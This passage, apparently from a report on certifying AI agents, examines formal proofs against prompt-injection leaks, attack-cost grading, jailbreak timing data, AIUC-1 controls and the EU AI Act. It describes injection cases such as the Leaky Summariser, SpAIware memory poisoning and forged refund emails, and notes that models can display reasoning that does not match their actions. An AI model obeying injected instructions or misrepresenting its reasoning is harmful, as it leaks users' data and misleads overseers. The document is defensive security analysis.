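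A theorem on paper covers a design, and programmers can introduce faults like those in CaMeL's interpreter when they implement it. Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so their proofs are about the same function that runs the agents. One theorem shows that if the model's replies come from a given probability distribution, the interpreter's results follow exactly the distribution in the noninterference theorem. An assessor normally has to check that an agent matches what its proof describes, but Lean has already checked this for the interpreter.

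The trusted base still includes Lean and the code that contacts the model over the network. Developers also have to label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools. The proofs treat tools and data sources as part of the program, but real mailboxes and banks are outside it.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference with exceptions requires someone to decide, for each task, what the agent may reveal. Dongol avoids this by comparing the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted content. If an attacker can learn something from the real agent that he couldn't learn from the reference agent, prompt injection caused the leak. Researchers had already applied this idea, called relative security, to processors that guess which instructions they will need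 and run them early.

A leak consists of two runs in which the user's secrets differ, the attacker sends the same content, and the attacker observes something different. With σ₁ and σ₂ as the secrets in runs 1 and 2, this means

Secrets(1) = σ₁, Secrets(2) = σ₂, Actions(1) = Actions(2), Observations(1) ≠ Observations(2)

The agent is relatively secure if, for each such leak, the reference agent also has a leak between σ₁ and σ₂ when it starts from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may have to send the reference agent something different to cause that leak.

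That allowance lets the calendar assistant pass. An injection that reads "send your calendar" works only on the real agent, but an ordinary meeting request would make the reference agent send the same calendar. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it add the code to its reply, the real agent fails, because no email makes the reference agent do this.

The allowance can also be too generous. For example, a service might accept one guess at a four-digit PIN and answer yes or no, but an injection could make it reveal the PIN. The service would still pass, because an attacker of the reference agent could tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. Dongol therefore defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which the service fails. This version fixes the reference agent's input before anyone picks the secrets.

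### What the attacker can see and do

Dongol's threat model has three axes, and a verdict holds only for a stated position on each.

| Axis | Possible positions |
|---|---|
| What the attacker observes | At the event level, the content and order of the messages that reach him; at the step level, also their timing; with "views", also refused requests or which of his pages the agent reads |
| How he controls the model | He chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them |
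| What an obeyed instruction does | It makes one tool call, runs a whole program, or corrupts an isolated model's answer |

The proofs are strong because they assume the attacker controls the model. They cover the worst model within these limits, so they don't depend on a success rate from a test. This assumption also counts against defences that rely on the model's cooperation. Dongol proves that no way of marking untrusted text secures an agent against such a model, since for every marking there is a model that obeys the marked text anyway.

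Which leaks a certificate rules out depends on its observation level. At the event level, Dongol compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between one read and the next. An injection could make the agent fetch a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The attacker may then see a request in one case and none in the other, which reveals the secret. The step level counts this as a leak, but the event level doesn't, because it doesn't compare these two runs.

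### The Leaky Summariser and the fence theorem

Dongol's simplest example is the Leaky Summariser. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan is for the agent to read her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, but this plan doesn't require it. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page from his server with the account number attached. When the model follows the instruction, the number appears in the attacker's server log. The reference agent never fetches anything. The attacker can therefore distinguish two runs of the real agent with different account numbers, but not two such runs of the reference agent, so the real agent isn't relatively secure.

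In the Fenced Summariser, the monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as it lets the email in, a step Dongol calls a fence. The model still tries to call the tool, but the monitor silently denies the call. The attacker sees nothing, and Alice gets her summary.

The protection depends on when the plan withdraws the sending tool. If the agent reads the email and then a secret before losing the tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret. If the plan withdraws the tool between the two reads, the secret is protected, but an injection can still leak data already in the agent's memory. Only withdrawing the tool before the agent reads any untrusted content prevents both leaks.

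The fence theorem extends this from one email to every plan and every text the attacker could write. Its conditions are:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads untrusted content.
- At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call, and no later trusted input gives any of them back.
- Each injection makes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't choose its moment by inspecting a secret or the monitor's response.
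- The attacker observes at the event level, and denied calls have no effect he can see.
- The run ends.

For runs that may never end, the theorem also needs a fairness condition, which rules out a model that goes on obeying injections forever.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the real agent follows the plan, the reference agent takes the same step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it without changing its own state, and the reference agent waits. The attacker therefore sees the same events from both, and the agent also satisfies the stricter, uniform version. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the whole theory, which is about 31,600 lines long. Claude Code helped generate the proofs.

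The second condition restricts the agent most. An assessor has to assume that an injection can call any tool the model can reach, including tools the plan needs. If Alice wants the agent to reply to the email after reading it, blocking the sending tool also blocks her reply. An agent that handles emails in a loop has to get its tools back at some point. Dongol shows that this is safe if each round starts a fresh session in which the model retains nothing from earlier emails. In SpAIware, a real attack on ChatGPT, a web page planted an instruction in the product's long-term memory, which later conversations loaded. Dongol's model of the attack fails the test because the new session still contains the planted instruction. Treating the memory as untrusted content restores the guarantee.

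### Approving a tool or an exact call

A developer who can't use a fence may ask the user for approval instead. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and her approval lets the agent make its next sending call, whatever the call contains. If an injection causes the model to send her private data after she approves the reply but before the plan sends it, the data go to the attacker. The injected call also uses up her approval, so the monitor blocks her reply.

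If she approves the exact call, including its text, the monitor allows an injected call only when it would send exactly what she approved. Dongol proves this secure at the event level for any injection that makes sending calls and any model that meets the fairness condition. The system sends every approved reply and nothing else.

An attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether the private data equal the approved reply. If they do, the injected call passes and the message arrives one step early; otherwise it arrives on time. The agent therefore leaks a little information at the step level.

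For refunds, this means Alice should approve £40 to account 1234, not just "the refund". An assessor can check this by reading what the monitor compares, without running any attack.

Dongol also tests a simplified version of CaMeL's labels. In one example, the plan has an isolated model draft a reply from Alice's private notes and the attacker's email. The monitor blocks the reply because it carries the notes' private label. The isolated model therefore can't leak the notes whatever it does, but an honest reply is blocked too. In another example, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the isolated model's answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass the label check, and an injected answer can use them to reveal something about the notes. Explicit secrecy permits this kind of leak. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent it, but Dongol hasn't modelled that mode.

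### What relative security leaves out

Relative security covers only leaks. Dongol leaves out hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. The forged refund is one such attack, since the thief gets money but may learn nothing about the user. An agent could satisfy the fence theorem and still pay him if its plan approved refunds based on an email. Both the monitor that checks the approvals register and FIDES's rule on consequential calls address that attack.

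Agents whose model chooses every call are also out of scope. They have no plan fixed before the first untrusted read, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. This excludes the common design in which a model reads a result, decides what to do next and repeats. Dongol further excludes:

- systems of several agents
- side channels, through which information escapes by routes that the model of the system doesn't include
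- probabilistic or quantitative guarantees
- tool poisoning in general, although an appendix works through a reported case
- tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs
- mistakes by the planner

The theorems also assume that a trusted interpreter runs the plan, that every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, and that the attacker can't write to trusted sources. For example, a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source.

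### What a certificate could print

Each proof supports a statement that an assessor could sign after checking that the product meets the proof's assumptions. CaMeL is not in the table because its designers offer no comparable theorem.

| Proof | Sentence for the certificate |
|---|---|
| Reference monitor with an approvals register | Every refund that this system pays has a matching entry in the register. |
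| FIDES, explicit secrecy | No sequence of tool calls copies data labelled secret into anything labelled public, though the choice of calls may reveal secrets. |
| LLMbda, noninterference | Outputs labelled public reveal nothing about data labelled secret, whatever the model replies, except through whether the program finishes. |
| Dongol, fence theorem | If an injection makes a single call at a time fixed in advance, it reveals no difference in the user's data, through the content or order of messages, that the same plan could not reveal without it. |

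An assistant could satisfy all of these sentences and still be useless. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call is trivially relatively secure, and it would also earn the certificate about refunds.

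## The view that measured resistance can be certified as a cost of attack

None of those four sentences covers an email that leads the assistant to write a misleading summary. An assessor can still learn about this attack by hiring skilled people to attempt it and recording how much work it takes. The certificate would give the effort required, such as a week of an expert's time, and the buyer would decide whether that is enough. Buyers of safes have relied on grades like this for decades, although a burglar with enough time can open any safe.

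### How testers grade safes

ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), from the American testing organisation UL, sorts safes by the attack they withstood. A TL-15 safe withstood tools for 15 minutes. The TRTL classes add cutting torches. In classes ending in X6, testers could attack the whole body of the safe, while lower classes limit them to the door and front face. The last class in UL's published list (2009), TXTL-60X6, adds explosives and lasts an hour.

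The minutes count only the time when a tool is touching the safe, as the retailer Safe and Vault Store explains, so a real burglary takes much longer. Two people carry out every TL test, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. In a TL-15 test, they succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* says this class offers "a limited degree of protection".

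A TL-15 label has the three parts of a cryptographer's claim: an interface (the door and front face), a winning condition (the hole) and a resource limit (two people with hand tools for 15 minutes). But a cryptographer's claim covers every attacker within the limit, while UL knows only that its own testers failed. UL's requirements for vault doors, as reproduced by the manufacturer Lasting Safe, grade doors from 15 minutes to two hours and explicitly exclude explosives and the thermal lance.

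Fifteen minutes of resistance protects a safe because a burglar has to spend that time beside it, where someone may catch him, and spend it again at the next safe. Someone attacking an email assistant can practise at home on his own copy. Suppose he needs seven hours to find an email that works, his time is worth £100 an hour, and the assistant never refunds more than £40. Against one company he loses at least £660. If a thousand companies use the same assistant, the £700 comes to 70p per company. Reuse is realistic, because the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tuned against one model also worked on three others most of the time. A grade for software therefore has to separate the cost of finding an attack from the cost of repeating it.

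### The Common Criteria score

Under the evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), an evaluator scores the effort each attack takes on five factors and adds up the points to get the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and exploit it | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 for more than six months |
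| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The cheapest successful attack determines the product's grade.

| Points for the cheapest successful attack | The product resists attackers whose potential is |
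|---|---|
| 0–9 | Below every graded level |
| 10–13 | Basic |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | Moderate |
| 25 or more | High |

If a supplier claims resistance to High attackers and the evaluator finds an attack rated at 21 points, the product fails. An attack above the claimed level doesn't count against the product. FMV, the Swedish agency that runs a certification scheme, notes that an evaluation for resistance to Basic attackers would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. A buyer who hears of a successful attack on a certified product therefore needs to know how many points the attack would have scored.

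The manual assumes that whoever finds a weakness can write a script for attacking other copies, but it gives a single score for finding and exploiting the weakness. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association, explains that smart card evaluators score the two phases separately. They also use higher thresholds, so a card earns no grade if any attack on it scores 15 or less. An assistant shared by a thousand companies needs separate scores too.

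The numbers are based on judgement. The manual describes them as "not mathematically proven" and says evaluators should adjust them to the technology. It also warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit, may together justify a lower grade.

Some evaluators want to extend the scheme to AI. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) summarises a proposal from the Common Criteria's annual conference for a protection profile (a reusable set of requirements) that would fit any machine-learning system. Its presenters contrast it with evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model, and would apply ordinary penetration testing to the assets that a draft European standard lists for AI systems. An evaluator would still have to score an attack made through a well-worded email, which may need no inside knowledge or special equipment.

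### Expert hours for language models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how long experts take to find jailbreaks. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's then-newest chatbot. CybersecAsia identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and says OpenAI built further detection systems into its successor, GPT-5.6.

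AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes an earlier comparison between two systems released six months apart. Testers broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, and concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

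One figure per model would hide large differences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's testers, Davies (2025) put the time needed to break a model's safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also said models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. An assessor can't infer resistance from a model's general ability, which explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance in AISI's data. The assessor therefore has to measure each system separately and state which forbidden content a grade covers.

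Under the Common Criteria, the six-hour attack scores 6 points for expertise and 0 for time, and no others if the testers had unlimited access and used public knowledge and standard equipment. That is too few for the chatbot to earn a grade. But if the testers relied on extensive attack scripts, the manual allows an evaluator to count these as specialised equipment, which raises the total to 10, enough for resistance to Basic attackers. Without points for equipment, the chatbot would reach that grade only if the easiest attack took an expert more than two weeks. For resistance to High attackers, that attack would have to take more than six months.

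A buyer may also assume that these hours are the least time an attack would take. But if experts succeed after six hours, the quickest attack takes at most six hours, and somebody else may know a quicker one. The manual has an example where an evaluator can work out the minimum. A terminal accepts four-digit codes with no repeated digits and no simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 codes, and it allows about one guess a minute. Anyone who can only guess needs 42 hours on average. The evaluator gets this figure by counting the codes, without testing any attacker, which isn't possible for prompt injection because nobody can count the emails that would persuade an assistant.

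The hours may also measure the wrong resource. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### When every test attack fails

Testers sometimes never succeed, and then they have no hours to report. Statistics can still limit how often attacks work. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

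(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 5,000 failed attempts, the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A success rate just under this limit would still produce about six successes in 10,000 attempts. An attacker needs only one, and the chance of at least one would be 99.8%.

More trials can cheaply lower the upper limit on an attack's success rate. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, an assessor needs about three million trials with no successful attack. At a penny each, these would cost £30,000. Certification schemes for AI agents, such as AIUC-1, already include adversarial tests, and automation makes it affordable to run them in large numbers.

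The formula assumes independent trials, however, and a tool that rewrites a few attacks in thousands of ways doesn't produce them. If 5,000 emails are variations on 20 ideas, and a defence that stops one version of an idea stops them all, the assessor has only 20 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 14%, more than 200 times the limit for 5,000 independent trials.

The 3/n limit also applies only if real attacks come from the same source as the test attacks, and an attacker can use a different one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's fixed emails almost never worked on an assistant that their adaptive attacker nearly always defeated. Sending more of the fixed emails would not have revealed this weakness.

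### Repeated attempts

When some attacks succeed, a single success rate can mislead because it depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from prompt-injection tests by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Someone who wants a refund can send a hundred emails, so the hundred-attempt figure describes the risk better than the single-attempt figure.

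If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate after k attempts would be 1 − 0.953ᵏ. The measured rates rise more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. They are close to the rates from a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Measured | Same chance in every scenario | Two groups |
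|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The three figures don't show that the 37% are secure. Suppose attempts in that group succeed once in 10,000 times. A hundred attempts would break only about 1% of the group, so the figures would look almost the same as if the whole group were secure. After 10,000 attempts, though, the attacker would have broken 63% of the group, and 86% of all scenarios. Three points are too few to tell whether the curve levels off or keeps climbing slowly. They also don't show what happens when an attacker learns from each failure in ways the testers did not.

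OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The drop is real progress, but a refusal rate does not measure the cost of an attack. A buyer would need to know how the 8.5% grows when the same attacker tries ten or a hundred times.

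### What testing cannot establish

Engineers of aircraft software met the limits of testing long before language models existed. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that nobody could test software for long enough to show this. By the 3/n rule, it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

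Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate, and the software runs for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for another t without failing is about one half. By the same reasoning, after 5,000 attacks from one source have failed, such an assessor should give even odds that at least one of the next 5,000 will succeed.

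A refund assistant doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and testing can support much more modest claims. The greater difficulty is that both papers deal with failures in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to cause them. An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures, so a rare failure becomes common once he finds it.

Suppliers that combine defences to avoid long tests would still have to show that the defences fail independently. Two detectors that each miss 1% of attacks will together miss only one in 10,000 if their misses are independent. Butler and Finelli rejected the same reasoning for aircraft that run several versions of a program, because showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates takes as much testing as engineers hoped to avoid. With prompt injection, the attacker can write an email specifically to pass both detectors, so their misses may not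 be independent.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, raised a different problem in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). He argued that no observation can show that a system is secure, so nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require showing that a system without the measure is secure, but a system that has survived so far may not have met a capable attacker.

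Herley's argument applies less to a grade than to the advice that often comes with it. One expert can refute the claim "an expert needs at least 40 hours to cause a forged refund" by causing one in an afternoon. Advice such as "every company should buy assistants graded Moderate or better" is harder to refute. If a company with an ungraded assistant loses nothing for a year, the adviser can say it was lucky.

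A grade can become unfalsifiable if assessors score an attack only after it succeeds. An assessor who has certified resistance to Basic attackers can defend the certificate by counting the attacker's scripts as specialised equipment, as in the jailbreak example. To prevent this, the assessor has to publish the scoring rules for likely attacks before issuing the grade, and someone else should apply them afterwards.

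### How fast a grade expires

A safe's steel doesn't weaken in a year, and burglars' tools improve slowly. AI attackers have improved much faster, as AISI found with Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to test hacking ability. These tests involve breaking into a network rather than prompt injection, but they measure how much an attacker can do for a given price, which is what a grade depends on.

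According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The models could reach the network but had no login for it, and had to gain administrative control of the systems that held the company's research. Nobody had planted a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

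The price also fell between the two newer models. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

In July, an assessor who had tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol could have truthfully certified that it resisted OpenAI's latest model. By December that statement was out of date, although nobody had changed the network. Its Common Criteria score could have fallen too. A break-in that required experts in several fields for a month would have scored 12 points for time and expertise, while one by a layman running GPT-6.2 Astra for less than a day would score zero for both. An evaluator might count the model as bespoke equipment because AISI had switched off its safeguards,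 but that would add only 7 points. The manual already notes that freely distributed tools can make up for an attacker's lack of expertise.

AISI's conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models more access than AISI had intended. A defended company might resist for longer. But AISI notes that larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results, so $168 is not the lowest possible price of an attack.

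The result also depends on who designs the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, found no successful attacks by that model against "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls its own network hardened, but GPT-6 Astra broke into it every time. If a certificate described the target only as hardened, the buyer couldn't tell which of these two findings it resembled.

### Grades with dates, budgets and named attackers

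Supporters of grading can reply that a grade goes out of date only if it leaves out the conditions of the test. A safe's label gives the tools and the minutes, and an assessor can do the same for an assistant:

> From 1 to 12 December 2026, two testers experienced in prompt injection attacked version 3.1 of this assistant. They could use GPT-6.2 Astra, $5,000 of computing and up to 10,000 emails. They did not cause any refund that lacked a matching entry in the approvals register, but they caused the first misleading summary after 14 hours.

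This statement would remain true even if a better attacker appeared in March. It also reports the two harms separately, so the buyer can see that the summaries are the weak point.

Assessors have precedents for each part. The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh, 2022), sets skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, so that an evaluation fits a planned period. The Common Criteria let the writer of a security target describe the expected attackers by separate factors, such as expertise and specialised equipment, instead of only choosing an overall level.

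But the buyer wants to know how well the system will resist attacks next month, which a dated result doesn't show. An assessor can make the grade expire soon and repeat the test whenever a stronger model appears. This is affordable because attacks have become cheaper, and an assessor can also run one for a few hundred dollars. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A certificate could require such a reassessment to stay valid.

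Suppliers change their products too. A safe stays as it was when UL tested a sample of its design, but a company that rents its language model from a developer may find it updated overnight. The update may have made the assistant more or less resistant, and the 14 hours in the certificate were measured on a model no longer in use. The supplier can keep the grade meaningful by fixing the model version for the life of the certificate, but it then has to forgo improvements to the model's defences until the next test.

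## The view that certificates should cover controls and process

A certificate for an AI agent could work like a hotel's fire inspection. The inspector checks that the alarms work and that somebody services them, and guests don't take the approval as a promise that the hotel will never burn. Similarly, the assessor would confirm that the company limits what its agent can do, has outsiders attack it regularly, fixes the weaknesses they find and can switch it off, but would not claim that the agent will resist the next attacker.

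An assessor can verify every part of such a statement. For example, the company's records are enough to establish whether it tested the assistant in the last three months. They may not be enough to establish whether the assistant acted against its user's wishes, because that can depend on a fact nobody recorded, such as whether the department head approved a refund. Such a statement also holds up better than a grade measured in expert hours as attacks improve, because a company that has to retest every quarter will find out how much worse its assistant now performs.

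The obvious objection is that a company can implement every control on the list and still lose money to an attack. Supporters therefore have to show that the controls reduce harm, and that buyers won't take the certificate as a claim that the system resists attacks.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, is built mostly on this view. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also offers insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. According to Limebear in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the scheme has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them optional depending on what the agent does. Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. The requirements range from data protection and access rights to plans for handling failures.

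Requirement B001 covers adversarial testing by a third party. aiuc1.pages.dev's *Security*, a summary of the scheme, describes it as quarterly attacks using prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes it as an instruction to implement adversarial testing. In both descriptions, the company has to run tests, but there is no maximum success rate for attackers. Neighbouring requirements call for monitoring for injection patterns and filters on what the agent reads, which adaptive attackers can often get past.

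Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?*. It typically takes four to eight weeks. The company first decides which agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in its policies and safeguards and help it close them. AIUC then attacks the agents in production, trying among other things to inject prompts, extract data and trigger unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows.

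Participants in AIUC certification describe its final step differently. Schellman says the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate, while Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue it. Sensiba, another audit firm, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British certifier's role as auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

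Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that the certificate lasts twelve months and that the holder must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. AIUC may also update the standard each quarter. Companies often combine AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that certifies how an organisation manages AI in general and involves no test attacks on a particular agent.

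Companies often cite the number of tests, which varies a lot. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports more than 2,000 scenarios for UiPath, which sells automation software, and an earlier UiPath announcement mentions more than 1,000. The total is also a poor measure of testing for prompt injection, since it includes tests for invented facts, offensive content and other faults. If ElevenLabs had divided its tests evenly, each category would have had about 417. Even if all 417 attacks in a category failed and were independent of each other, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.7% under the 3/n rule.

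Limebear says the agents "underwent" these tests, which would be true whatever the results were. He adds that the scheme produces pass and fail rates for each category and that a company gets the certificate "upon passing", but he gives no pass mark. If 1% of 5,835 tests ended in a successful attack, about 58 attacks would have succeeded. A buyer can't tell from the certificate whether AIUC would accept that many, or whether two certified agents performed equally well. The audit report contains a full breakdown, so a buyer who can get it learns much more than the badge alone shows.

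### How controls limit a loss

The case for AIUC-1 is stronger where its controls limit what a successful attack can do. AIUC illustrates this with the risk of an unauthorised refund. The example comes from its reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the company matches this risk to particular controls:

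- D003.1 lets the agent use only approved tools and checks each call.
- D003.2 limits the rate or value of its transactions.
- D003.3 records every tool call.
- D003.4, which is optional, has a person approve sensitive actions.
- D004.1 has a tester attempt unauthorised actions, to see whether the other controls work.

The limits on transactions do the most against an attack of unknown form. Suppose ordinary software outside the model caps each refund at v pounds and allows r refunds a day, and the company needs t days to notice a theft and stop the agent. The loss L from forged refunds is then at most

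L ≤ v × r × t

If refunds are capped at £40 each and 20 a day, and someone notices the theft within three days, the thief gets at most £2,400. This limit holds for every email anyone could write, because the software counts refunds without reading emails. An assessor can inspect the settings, then try a £41 refund and a twenty-first refund on the same day.

The assessor can't verify t as easily, because forged refunds look like ordinary ones. A company that takes a month to notice them could lose £24,000. Rehearsals help, but staff may notice forged refunds sooner when they expect a test. The formula also covers only refunds. It can't put a price on a misleading summary, and no cap stops the assistant from writing one.

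AIUC wants financial institutions to track much the same quantities: the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions, and the time it takes to detect and reverse a wrong one. They would also record how many institutions depend on the same model or platform. If one email works on a thousand companies with the limits above, the total loss could reach £2.4 million even though each company's limits held.

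### The operating envelope

AIUC asks the Financial Stability Board to recommend that each high-risk deployment have a written conclusion about the specific system. The conclusion would identify the "operating envelope", meaning the conditions and limits within which the institution has approved the agent. It would also list the evidence, the material findings, the remaining risks, the person accountable for the decision, and the changes that require a new assessment.

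AIUC argues that testing a language model alone can't show whether an agent built on it is properly controlled. The same model might only draft replies at one company and issue refunds at another. The assessment therefore also has to cover the agent's tools, permissions, prompts and memory, and the points where a person approves an action.

The changes that trigger reassessment include a new model version, an edited system prompt, a new tool, a higher transaction limit and any change in the threat environment. AIUC prefers to retest only what a change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. These triggers cover a supplier whose rented model changes overnight, but only if the supplier finds out, so AIUC lists a duty on providers to announce changes among the evidence a company might keep. With quarterly tests alone, a company that switches models every month would run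 two out of every three models without AIUC ever attacking them.

AIUC also cautions against relying on the agent's own explanations. Models can display reasoning that doesn't match the steps they took, so AIUC wants institutions to log what the agent read, which tools it called, the results of the policy checks and who approved the action. An investigator could use these records to establish how a forged refund went through, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal that the approval was false.

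These proposals are more cautious than most marketing for AIUC-1. AIUC writes that the institution, not the assessor or the tool's provider, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But one of its control objectives is that a system "prevents or detects" prompt injection, which no assessor can confirm for every injection.

### The European Union's AI Act

AIUC-1 is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems. Such systems include software that screens job applicants, like the recruiter's system that an applicant might attack with a hidden line in a CV. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and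 control several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for "resilient". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) relates the legal terms to those of machine learning and examines whether providers could put the requirements into practice. Its analysis is partly meant to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that Article 15(2) refers to. Until such methods exist, two providers can both follow Article 15 while interpreting it quite differently.

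For most high-risk systems, including recruitment software, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the provider's declaration is not a third-party certificate. The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were late. Under the proposal, the duties would apply to systems such as recruitment software by December 2027 at the latest.

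One of those standards is prEN 18282, published in draft as *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In May 2026 they sent the draft to national standards bodies for comment, a stage called enquiry, and its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. If CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission lists it in the Union's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

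The drafters state that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". They aim for proportionate measures in line with the state of the art. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. A provider could therefore meet a legal duty of resilience by following a standard that doesn't guarantee resistance to every attack, because Article 15(5) itself requires only appropriate measures. Buyers shouldn't treat compliance as such a guarantee.

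The draft defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in which someone embeds instructions in data to make a system behave "contrary to its intended use". Intended use is easier to check than a user's wishes, because the provider can write it down. However, the definition, read literally, excludes the refund email that falsely reports an approval, because the email contains no instruction and paying approved refunds is the assistant's intended use.

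For poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. It covers threats to generative models, including language models, in one undivided clause of about a page. The part on adversarial testing covers how to identify relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. The clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with the start of four other clauses, so it has little room for thresholds tailored to each kind of attack.

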